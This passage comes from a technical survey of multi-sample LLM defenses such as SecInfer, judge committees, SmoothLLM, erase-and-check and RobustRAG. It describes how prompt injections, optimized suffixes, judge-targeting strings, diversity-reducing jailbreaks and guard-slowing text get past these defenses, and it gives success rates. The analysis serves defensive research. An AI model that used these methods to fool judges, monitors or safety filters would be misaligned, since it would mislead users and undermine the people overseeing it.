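4. If the task is open-ended, group the responses by meaning and take the most central response from each group. A judge LLM then reads these responses and the user's instruction, and picks the best response or rejects them all.

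The judge gets no information about group sizes. It can therefore choose one correct response over four that follow the attacker, but it also gives one contaminated response the same weight as four correct ones. Liu and colleagues leave the reasoning in the responses because it can reveal an attack, for example when a model that has switched tasks mentions its new instruction.

### The same attack against different selectors

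Liu and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack was a handwritten injection that falsely says the user's task is finished and then gives a new one. They used six user tasks and eight attacker tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. The table's ASR column gives the range of attack success rates over the six user tasks, and the last two columns show how often the model still did two of those tasks correctly.

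| Method | ASR | News topics correct | Questions about a paragraph correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 54–87% | 9% | 6% |
| One response with reasoning | 17–37% | 19% | 45% |
| Self-consistency vote | 34–45% | 22% | 23% |
| Best-of-N with a reward model | 6–21% | 71% | 54% |
| SecInfer | 0% | 81% | 64% |

The vote did badly. On five of the six tasks, a single response with reasoning had a lower ASR than self-consistency, which used several.

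Voting probably contributed little even to the improvement over no defense. On the news task, self-consistency lowered the ASR from 64% to 35%. But if 64% of individual responses follow the attacker, a majority of five responses will do so at least 57% of the time, no matter how the successful attacks are distributed across prompts. Voting can therefore explain at most 7 points of the drop. The rest must have another cause, most likely the step-by-step reasoning that self-consistency normally includes.

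The samples may also have been too similar. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1 for Llama, compared with 0.7 for the GPT models they tested. If self-consistency also ran Llama at 0.1, it came close to counting the same vote several times.

Best-of-N did much better, although its reward model only estimates how much people would like a response. A verdict on a film review is a poor answer to a question about a news article, so the reward model probably gave it a low score.

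SecInfer's 0% ASR is partly a result of how the tasks are set up. Three of the six tasks are multiple-choice, and for these the system can return only A, B, C or D. None of the attacker's tasks has such an answer, so the ASR had to be about zero whatever the attack did. A single response put through the same filter would also have scored zero. Accuracy on the user's task is more informative here. For news topics, it was 81% under attack and 86% without one, which is a good result.

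The open-ended tasks test the judge properly. On these tasks, the ASR, which counts how often the attacker got the intended answer, was 0% under the handwritten attack and at most 2% under attacks optimized with GCG. But the GCG attacks cut the share of correct answers to questions about a paragraph from 72% to 34%.

### Sampling and selection separately

Liu and colleagues also varied the two steps one at a time. The user's task was answering questions about a paragraph, and the attacker's was sentiment classification. In the sampling step, combining varied system prompts with random token choice worked better than using either alone. With more samples, the attack success rate quickly fell toward zero, while the share of correct answers took longer to level off.

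For selection, the judge did better than a random pick, the largest cluster or a reward model. It also beat a judge that read all five responses and a judge that read the final answers without the reasoning. These tests suggest that both steps help, but they cover only one pair of tasks on one model.

The quality of the judge mainly affected accuracy without an attack. With Llama 3.1 8B as its own judge, the ASR was still only 4%, but accuracy without an attack fell to 53%, compared with 68% for the undefended model. That accuracy was 72% with Qwen3-8B as the judge and 75% with GPT-4.1. A weak judge often rejects or passes over good answers, even when nobody is attacking.

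### Six attacks designed for SecInfer

Liu and colleagues then attacked their own defense in six ways, four of which used GCG. Without an attack, Llama 3.1 8B did the user's task correctly 29% to 86% of the time, depending on the task.

| Attack | Highest ASR | User's task correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model not to reason | 0% | 28–71% |
| Optimize against substitute system prompts | 3% | 19–52% |
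| Pass an instruction through the model to the judge | 0% | 25–70% |
| Optimize against both the model and the judge | 3% | 22–69% |
| Optimize all of the data | 5% | 0–7% |
| Optimize against the real system prompts | 6% | 1–12% |

The attack on the real system prompts closely resembles the joint attacks on image ensembles. It sums the loss over all five prompts and searches for one piece of text that makes the model do the attacker's task under all of them. The search left almost no correct answers, so varying the system prompts no longer helped the user.

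The ASR stayed low anyway, compared with 55% to 72% for the same attack without the defense. The filter and the judge are probably the reason, but the optimized text may instead have only confused a model that had been asked to reason, so that it did neither task. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the five responses followed the attacker, which would have settled the question.

The attacker had to know the exact wording of five short system prompts to do this much damage. The defender can easily replace these prompts, but attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal them.

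When the attacker optimized all the data, no defense could have completed the user's task, because the original data was gone. Accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks was 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the system was probably returning no valid answer.

The attack on both the model and the judge is the most relevant test of the selector, but it may have been weak. Although the attacker knew the parameters of both, the highest ASR was no better than for the attack that used substitute system prompts and ignored the judge. The joint attack had to make the model copy an optimized string into its response so that the string would sway the judge. Liu and colleagues optimized these two stages one after the other with default settings. A longer search, or one that optimized both stages together, might do better.

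SecInfer's developers ran all these tests, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared. Image defenses often proved much weaker than their original evaluations suggested, so the near-zero ASRs need confirmation from somebody trying to break SecInfer.

SecInfer worked well when combined with a model trained to resist prompt injection. Under GCG, the trained model alone followed the attacker's instructions 25% to 63% of the time. Adding SecInfer reduced this to 0%, and accuracy on news topics was 81%, compared with 67% for SecInfer on the ordinary model. However, because of the extra samples, SecInfer took 0.61 seconds per request on one GPU, about seven times as long as the undefended model.

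### When the attacker answers the user's question

SecInfer selects responses that do the user's task, so it is less effective when the attacker's preferred response also does that task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. When both the user's and the attacker's tasks were sentiment classification, the defense lowered the ASR only from 90% to 79%. When both were summarization, the ASR fell from 38% to 28%.

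This is a serious limitation because many realistic attacks are of this kind. One harm Liu and colleagues describe is a summary of product reviews that calls the product useless, which is the type of answer the user asked for. A false review might be enough to cause this, without a hidden instruction.

The judge can't catch this kind of attack because it receives only the user's instruction and the candidate responses, not the reviews, and must pick the most plausible response. Withholding the original data makes it harder to inject the judge directly, but also prevents the judge from checking an answer against its source.

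SecInfer also did well on two sets of tests for AI agents, which act by calling software tools. It cut the ASR from 21% to 2% on AgentDojo and from 37–68% to at most 2% on InjecAgent. In these tests, the attacker tries to trigger a tool call of their choosing. Such a call is easier to recognize when it is unrelated to the user's request than when it changes only a detail, such as the recipient of a payment the user asked for.

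### Why a judge is a new target

A vote counts labels, so a response containing the words "count this answer twice" still counts once. An LLM judge receives the response as text in the same input as its own instructions, so a candidate response can include an instruction to the judge. A reward model falls between the two. It also takes the text as input, and an attacker can optimize that text to raise its score, but it outputs only a number.

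Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, attacked judges that compare two answers, A and B. They used GCG to find a string s that, when added to answer B, maximizes

P(judge picks B) − P(judge picks A)

On two small open judges, this changed the verdict in 31% to 32% of attempts. Random text of the same length did so in 1% to 2% of attempts, and a handwritten plea to choose B did so in about 5%. Shuffling the tokens of successful strings cut their success rate to about 3%, so the attack depended on the order of the tokens as well as the tokens themselves. Maloyan and colleagues always attacked answer B and didn't swap the order of the answers. A judge that checked both orders might have been harder to fool.

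The best-known optimized attack on judges is JudgeDeceiver, by Shi and colleagues. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 89% to 99% for it, but Maloyan and colleagues measured 23% to 24%. The two papers may describe different versions of the attack. The survey describes one that uses gradients to optimize the injected text, whereas Maloyan and colleagues describe universal templates that need no separate optimization for each case. Either way, the higher success rates may not hold for other judges and tasks.

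Attackers often don't need optimization. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks on several judges, and the most successful was a handwritten injection like the one Liu and colleagues used against Llama. In tests on translations, the injection raised the score of a bad answer 95% of the time, but when the judge had to compare the bad answer with a good one, it chose wrongly only 51% of the time. These figures measure different things, because the first counts any unearned increase in the score as a success, even one too small to change a decision. Still, it makes sense that comparisons are harder to attack, because the injection has to make the judge prefer the bad answer to a good one it can also see.

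Adding candidates also seemed to help. As Li and colleagues increased the number from two to ten, the judge generally picked the attacked answer less often, with the sharpest drop between two and three. Some of this decline is expected, because a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

Judges can fail even when the candidates contain no instructions, so removing instructions is not a complete defense. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested models that check whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. Two large open models accepted a stock phrase that normally introduces reasoning, with no reasoning after it, 60% to 90% of the time.

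Existing protections that make judges harder to attack also make them much worse at handling clean answers. In tests by Li and colleagues, splitting the text into unusual tokens lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from about 60% to 17%, but the judge kept only 30% of its usefulness on clean answers. A separate LLM that looked for attacks lowered the ASR to 27% but wrongly rejected a third of clean answers. Marking where the answer begins and ends, or reminding the judge of its task, made no clear difference.

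These attacks on judges would be harder against a defense like SecInfer. In most of the tests, the judge read text that the attacker wrote. With SecInfer, the judge reads a response that another model generates from the attacker's data, so the attack has to survive that step. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, it rarely did. A jailbreaker has an easier task because they write the whole prompt and can openly ask the model to include certain text in its answer.

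Judges also make mistakes when nobody is targeting them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses, mostly to attacks, that an automated judge had labeled harmful. People found only 1,437 of them harmful. This is a hard test because some of the attacks try a huge number of variations and so tend to find the judge's false alarms. But other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. A defense that counts a judge's labels as votes would get very unreliable votes in these conditions.

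### Committees of judges

A defender can have several judges vote. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested committees of three, five and seven models, using the majority verdict and the median score. Attacks on single judges succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the rate fell to as low as 10% to 19% with seven judges of different designs, and they consider this the strongest protection in Maloyan and Namiot's study.

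The gain is substantial, but the usual mathematical argument for voting doesn't explain it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this argument assumes independent members. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks built for one judge worked on another 50% to 63% of the time, so the judges share many weaknesses. An attacker who knows the committee could also search for text that fools most of its members at once, as attackers did with image ensembles.

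The committees also required at least 60% agreement before making a decision, or five votes in a committee of seven. If all seven members would normally agree, an attacker needs to change five votes to control the verdict but only three to prevent one. Participants in a public competition that Maloyan and Namiot studied had almost the same goal, as they wrote short essays designed to make LLM judges disagree. The winning entry overloaded the judges with rare words and then told them what score to give. Disagreement can be a useful warning sign, but if a system stops whenever its judges disagree, attackers can easily stop it by causing disagreement.

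### Making the candidates alike

A selector can only choose from the candidates it receives. If every candidate is harmful, even a perfect judge can do no more than refuse. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* tests an attack based on this idea, called RefDiv, against best-of-N sampling. RefDiv is a genetic search over prompts that tries to make the candidate responses both similar and compliant. It favors prompts with a high value of

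−(1 − α) · D − α · H

H is the entropy of the tokens in the candidates, −Σ p log p, where p is each token's share of the total. It is low when the candidates keep using the same few tokens. D is how much H changes when a fixed set of agreeing phrases is added to the candidates, so a low D suggests that they already resemble those phrases. The search puts H and D on a common scale and gradually raises α from 0 to 1, so it selects first for agreement (low D) and later for similarity (low H).

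When best-of-N used the PairRM reward model to choose among eight candidates, RefDiv succeeded on 46.5% of harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 92.6% against Gemma 3 27B. AutoDAN, a similar genetic search that ignores diversity, succeeded on 36.8% and 74.9%. RefDiv also outperformed AutoDAN on both models when a tree search, which builds and compares answers in stages, replaced best-of-N. Adding candidates didn't reliably reduce RefDiv's success.

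That last result makes sense if the attack raises the chance p that each candidate is harmful, because extra samples protect the user only if some of them are likely to be harmless. All eight candidates are harmful 17% of the time when p = 0.8 and 92% of the time when p = 0.99.

It is less clear that low diversity causes the harm. Eight refusals can be as similar as eight harmful answers, and a prompt that reliably gets the model to comply will usually produce similar answers. RefDiv also optimizes directly for compliance, especially early in the search, so its advantage over AutoDAN shows that the combined objective works well but doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. A comparison between attacks also doesn't show whether eight candidates are more or less safe than one.

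The choice of selector affected success rates more than the choice of attack. Replacing PairRM with a different reward model reduced RefDiv's success rate on Llama to 27% and AutoDAN's to 17%. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N against prompt injection, where it also helped considerably but did not stop the attack.

### Forcing a refusal or a failure

A jailbreaker gains nothing by making their own request fail, but an attacker can benefit from causing failures when their text ends up in somebody else's request, as in prompt injection, or when many people share a safeguard. A company might want to stop an assistant from summarizing bad reviews of its products, or a criminal might want to disable a security tool that relies on an LLM.

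A veto is especially vulnerable to attackers who want to cause refusals, because they need to trigger only the most sensitive checker. Each additional layer makes it harder for an attacker to control the output but easier to cause a refusal. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates attacks that use false alarms to block legitimate requests, either through adversarial prompts or by poisoning the data used for further training. The ordinary over-refusal rate, already high in some stacks, is therefore a lower bound on how often an attacker could cause refusals.

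An attacker can also slow a safeguard down instead of triggering it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that imitates the structure of a guard model's analysis and makes the model reason for far longer than necessary. The guards used 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and in complete agent systems the delay grew by up to 148 times. The attacker needed no access to the agent or its guard, because text optimized on one open model also worked on eight other guard models.

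An attacker who makes the guard run out of time can force a failure if the system then blocks the action, or bypass the guard if the system lets the action through. *From Shield to Target* reports such bypasses. Multi-sample defenses may be even more exposed to this attack, since they run the model several times before the judge starts.

### Which attacks carry over

The main attack on image aggregators replaces the aggregation rule with a smoother one to recover the gradient. This technique matters much less for LLMs. A vote or a judge's choice still blocks gradients, but many of the best attacks on LLMs don't use them. A handwritten injection that contaminates most samples beats a vote, and the attacker doesn't have to model the vote.

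Optimizing one input against all the samples carries over to LLM defenses, but when a good selector is in place, it has so far been much better at ruining answers than at controlling them. In SecInfer's own evaluation, this kind of attack reduced the user's success rate to almost nothing, while the attacker's stayed at or below 6%. A failed task may be tolerable when the LLM is summarizing web pages, but an attacker may want nothing more than to make a security monitor fail.

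The most important new attacks exploit the text that the selector reads. Judges are clearly vulnerable when attackers write the candidates themselves, but there is little evidence that attackers can reliably make a model write candidates that fool its judge. An easier way to get past SecInfer is to supply a false but plausible answer to the user's own question. Taking more samples or using a judge that follows instructions better won't fix that, because the judge would need to know whether the answer is true.

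## When voting gives a guarantee

Nearly all the robustness figures so far came from running an attack, and a better attack could lower them. Some defenses that combine several runs come with a certificate, a proof that a decision cannot change under any attack of a stated kind and size. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defense, as long as the attack stays within the stated limits. The proof's value depends on whether real attackers have to stay within those limits.

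### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Earlier work had already proved weaker guarantees for it when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. They start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is Gaussian noise

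The noise has a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and f assigns the winning one to a share pA of the noisy copies. Then g gives the same answer for every change δ to the image whose length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28, so R is about 0.32. The formula also works with more classes, as long as pA is above one half.

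The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what the defender has observed:

1. The attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. The defender knows only that f assigns the winning class to 90% of the original cloud. Many classifiers would do that, and some of them lose more of the cloud than others when it moves.
3. The one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with 90% of the original cloud on the winning side.
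4. After the move, the share still on the winning side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

In the example, even with the worst possible classifier, the top class keeps 68% of the votes after a move of 0.2, but only 38% after a move of 0.4. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so the guarantee holds even if the network masks its gradients.

If f has a flat boundary, smoothing changes none of its decisions, and R is exactly the distance to that boundary. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' analysis of a simple case, in which the vote canceled the noise and restored the undefended classifier. There, smoothing lets the defender prove how robust the classifier already was, but doesn't make it more robust. For neural networks, however, Cohen and colleagues found that smoothing improved robustness over an undefended network.

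### What the proof costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.001^(1/n):

| Copies, all in agreement | pA is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

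Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system keep declining with a change that brings the vote close to even but is too small to alter the winner.

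The noise also lowers accuracy. These are the results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the limits in most of the attacks described so far. An attacker who may change every value by 8/255 can make a change of length 12 in a photograph with 150,000 color values, four times the largest radius in the table. Cohen and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a larger radius would require knowing more about f than pA, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same pA would give a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to guarantee against other kinds of change by using other kinds of noise,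 and lists several studies that found a built-in trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### SmoothLLM's theorem

Robey and colleagues adapted the vote to text and proved a theorem about it. They call an attack string k-unstable if it stops working exactly when k or more of its characters change. Let α be the probability that one randomly altered copy of the prompt fails to produce a jailbreak, which is 1 − p in the earlier binomial formula for the vote. Ten copies then stop the attack 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 0.2% of the time if α is 0.1. (A tie of five to five counts as a success for the defense.)

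To find α, the defender needs to know how many of the random edits land in the attack string. If the prompt has m characters, the attack string has s of them, and the system edits M, then

P(i edits land in the string) = C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

α is the probability that at least k edits land in the string, minus a small correction for replacements that happen to pick the same character again. The published formula has C(M, i) as its first term, which looks like a misprint because the probabilities then don't generally add up to one.

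The result is very sensitive to the settings. In the tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the attack string. If k is 8, α is about 0.78, and ten copies stop the attack 99% of the time. Editing 5% changes only eight characters, and all eight would have to be in the attack string, so α falls below 1% and the defense almost never works.

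The calculation is sound, but the defender cannot know k. In SmoothLLM's theorem, k is a property of a string the attacker chose, and an attacker can choose one that survives edits. Randomized smoothing differs because the defender measures pA on the image the system received.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked whether real attack strings are k-unstable. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell gradually as they swapped more characters, roughly following

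0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The chance that an altered attack string still works never reaches zero, so there is no k beyond which every string fails. The paper therefore proposes a weaker condition, that a string with at least k changes still works with probability at most ε. Its main example sets k to 6 and ε to 0.05 for a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and 24 edits, which puts α at about 0.93 or higher. The paper suggests ten copies to stop 95% of attacks, though by its own formula two copies would stop 99%.

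The weaker condition is more realistic, but the data don't quite support the way SmoothLLM uses it. The condition applies to a single string, while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose 5% of strings survive any edit and the rest always fail. The average success rate is still 5%, and SmoothLLM lets through 5% of attacks no matter how many copies it makes. With ten copies, the formula would predict about 0.002%. The curve also describes ordinary GCG strings, and an attacker who searched for strings more likely to survive edits would produce a different curve.

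### The guarantee for Disrupt-and-Rectify

The 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues has the word "guaranteed" in its title. Its theorem applies to any majority vote over altered prompts. The system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the required probability is 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but 0.70 is enough by the exact binomial formula. For two copies, the faster setting they recommend, the required probability is above 1, so the theorem can't give a 95% guarantee.

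It is harder to show that an attack prompt gets refused that often. Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises by at least a fixed amount, L, for each additional unit of editing. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast something can change and doesn't guarantee that it changes. If a jailbreak keeps its meaning through the edits, its refusal rate may hardly rise, and then the theorem gives no guarantee. Some prompts are clearly like this, since adaptive PAIR still beat the full method 22% of the time on Vicuna.

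### Erasing a short suffix

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, limit how much text the attacker may add, and make no assumption about how fragile it is. Their defense, erase-and-check, works like this:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens.
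3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version.

The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The system therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the original request.

The filter doesn't need to resist attacks for the guarantee to hold. Kumar and colleagues used GCG to attack a filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model. On its own, the filter judged every harmful prompt safe once the attack added 20 tokens. Inside erase-and-check, the same filter has a certified detection rate of 100% on 120 test requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified rate is 92% on 520 requests, and 97% of harmless prompts pass when d is 20.

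A majority vote would do worse than this veto. With a long suffix, most of the shortened versions still contain part of it, and the attacker may be able to get all of those past the filter. Kumar and colleagues prove that a vote could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, or 10 instead of 20 when d is 20. Even that guarantee requires the filter to recognize the harmful request after some of the request's own words have been erased.

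The certificate doesn't cover false alarms. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want their own harmless prompt rejected, but an attacker who plants text in other people's prompts may want those prompts rejected.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 40-token prompt and d = 20, the number of versions to check is:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions |
|---|---|
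| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 600 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 600 billion |

In the scattered case, even the fast DistilBERT filter needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six added tokens.

The 97% for harmless prompts would probably be lower in ordinary use. ChatGPT wrote the test prompts, which averaged about 15 tokens, and a longer prompt gives the filter more chances for a false alarm. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, erase-and-check cut the share of instructions that Vicuna followed from 38% to 19%.

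However, it worked well in that comparison against some attacks its certificate doesn't cover. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so erasing tokens doesn't recover the original, but PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to 6%, or 12% when it could adapt to the defense. None of the voting defenses did as well. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 37% of the time.

### One document, one vote

The most convincing text certificates come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages and an LLM uses them to answer a question. An attacker may plant a passage among the results. Most defenses let the LLM read all the passages together, so one planted passage can affect every sample.

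RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024), runs the LLM separately on each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. A planted passage, whatever it contains, can spoil only one of these answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the combining rule is a simple vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker plants one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage. Of the nine honest passages that remain, five support answer A, three support B, and one gives no answer. The planted passage can bring B to at most four votes, so A still wins. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones. An attacker who can rewrite existing passages can also take votes away from the winner, so the lead among the original passages must be more than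 twice the number of rewritten ones.

This proof covers false statements as well as hidden instructions. A false product review, which SecInfer's judge couldn't detect, counts as one vote among many.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions. In one, the defender extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the LLM answer the question again using only the most frequent keywords. To certify the result, the defender works out which keywords an attacker could add to the final list or keep off it, runs the LLM on every possible list, and takes the worst answer.

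The other method works one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. Each run adds between 0 and 1 to a token's total, so a planted passage has limited influence. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token that the LLM would generate without any passages.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy. In most of the tests, the attacker could plant one passage among ten. The success rates of two known kinds of attack fell from more than 90% to about 10% against RobustRAG.

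Reading passages separately makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several of them. The system can read passages in small groups, but then one planted passage spoils its whole group. No method can help if the planted passages outnumber the useful ones, since even a careful person with only those passages couldn't tell which to believe.

### Fluent jailbreaks break the assumptions

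In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several of these defenses on prompts that don't meet the theorems' conditions. They collected 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. They tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The figures are attack success rates:

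| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 13.2% |

On average, none of the three defenses made a useful difference. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. For each prompt, the filter judged the shortened versions either all safe or all unsafe. This makes sense, because a role-play has no added string the defense could remove to reveal a plain request.

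The theorems are correct, since they never covered such prompts. The averages also rest on fewer informative conversations than the 600 to 1,200 run per defense, because four of the six models refused every prompt without a defense, and only Granite and Phi-4 could show any benefit.

The rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% is the most worrying result. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos disturb the surface patterns that trigger the model's refusals. The vote alone can't explain the rise, because a vote of ten multiplies a prompt's chance of success by at most 1.23, which would raise 24% to about 30%. But the rise could be partly luck, because its p-value is about 0.03 and the study included 30 such comparisons with no correction for multiple comparisons.

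The erase-and-check column is another reason for caution. A filter can only block prompts, so it shouldn't raise an attack's success rate, yet the rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%. Differences between runs or a quirk of the test setup must have caused the increase, and could have affected the Phi-4 results too.

The largest change for any model and defense was an improvement. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides random words, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote. It cut the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, which is very unlikely to be chance. But on Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%.

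Nobody adapted the prompts to the defenses, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The four models that refused everything weren't safe in general. When Pratap and colleagues split harmful requests over four turns, DeepSeek-R1 complied 75.7% of the time, even with a monitor checking the conversation after each turn.

### How many samples a certificate needs

A vote over a few altered copies is weak evidence even about the prompt being tested. If exactly half of all possible altered copies would lead to a refusal, there is no true majority, but N sampled copies could still all lead to refusals by chance, with probability 1/2^N. This is 3.1% for five copies and 1.6% for six. A 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so six unanimous refusals are the fewest that can establish a majority.

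Pratap and colleagues get the same answer from the lower end of the interval, which is 0.025^(1/N) after a unanimous vote of N copies. It is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so six are needed to put it above one half. Five are enough if the defender cares only about the lower end and puts the whole 5% there. If the vote isn't unanimous, the defender needs more copies. With ten, at least nine must agree, because eight or more refusals would happen by chance 5.5% of the time.

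When SmoothLLM uses ten copies, a five-to-five tie is enough for it to choose a response, but a tie certifies nothing. Even six refusals out of six would guarantee little. The true refusal rate could still be 54%, and at that rate a vote of ten copies of the same prompt would let the attack through 28% of the time. An attacker who resubmitted the prompt a few times would probably succeed.

### Limits that attackers can't avoid

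A jailbreaker has no original prompt to stay close to, so a text certificate needs a different limit, one that someone other than the attacker can enforce.

SmoothLLM's theorem assumes k-instability, which the defender can't enforce because attackers don't have to use fragile strings. The theorem is therefore best read as an explanation of why the defense works against GCG.

A service can partly enforce a limit on suffix length. If it accepts at most 100 tokens and erase-and-check erases up to 100, the certificate covers every suffix that fits. This takes about 100 filter runs per prompt. The certificate stops people from attaching a ready-made string to a harmful request, but the service can't stop an attacker from rewording the request, which makes the string unnecessary.

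A limit on the number of planted documents is the most realistic of the three, since the attacker often controls only a small part of what the system reads. It makes sense for a company archive where each supplier can upload one file, or for reviews that only verified buyers can write. It is less safe on the open web, where one person can publish many pages about an obscure subject and fill most of the search results. A system could group all the passages from one publisher so extra pages wouldn't add votes. The attacker would then have to pose as several publishers, which is harder but possible.

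## How to test a multi-sample LLM defense

Most multi-sample defenses have no certificate that covers realistic attacks, so confidence in them has to come from testing. A failed attack is good evidence for a defense only if the attack was strong. Weak attacks made many image defenses look robust, and LLM defenses have the same problem.

### Twelve defenses, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses of four kinds. Some add wording to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter the model's inputs or outputs, and two rely on a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

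All their attacks follow the same loop: propose some candidates, score them, keep the best, and use those to propose better ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

- gradient search with GCG, against one defense only;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker LLM on the scores of its own attempts;
- an evolutionary search, in which an LLM rewrites promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case;
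- a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, they picked the methods that seemed most likely to work. The table shows the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. The standard attack is a fixed injection that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defense | Standard attack | Adaptive search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
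| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Most of the other defenses did no better. The search raised the ASR against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from the 2% its developers had reported to 96%. Reinforcement learning beat circuit breakers on every request, although circuit breakers had held up best in the tests by Beyer and colleagues. The earlier *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, bypassed eight defenses, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

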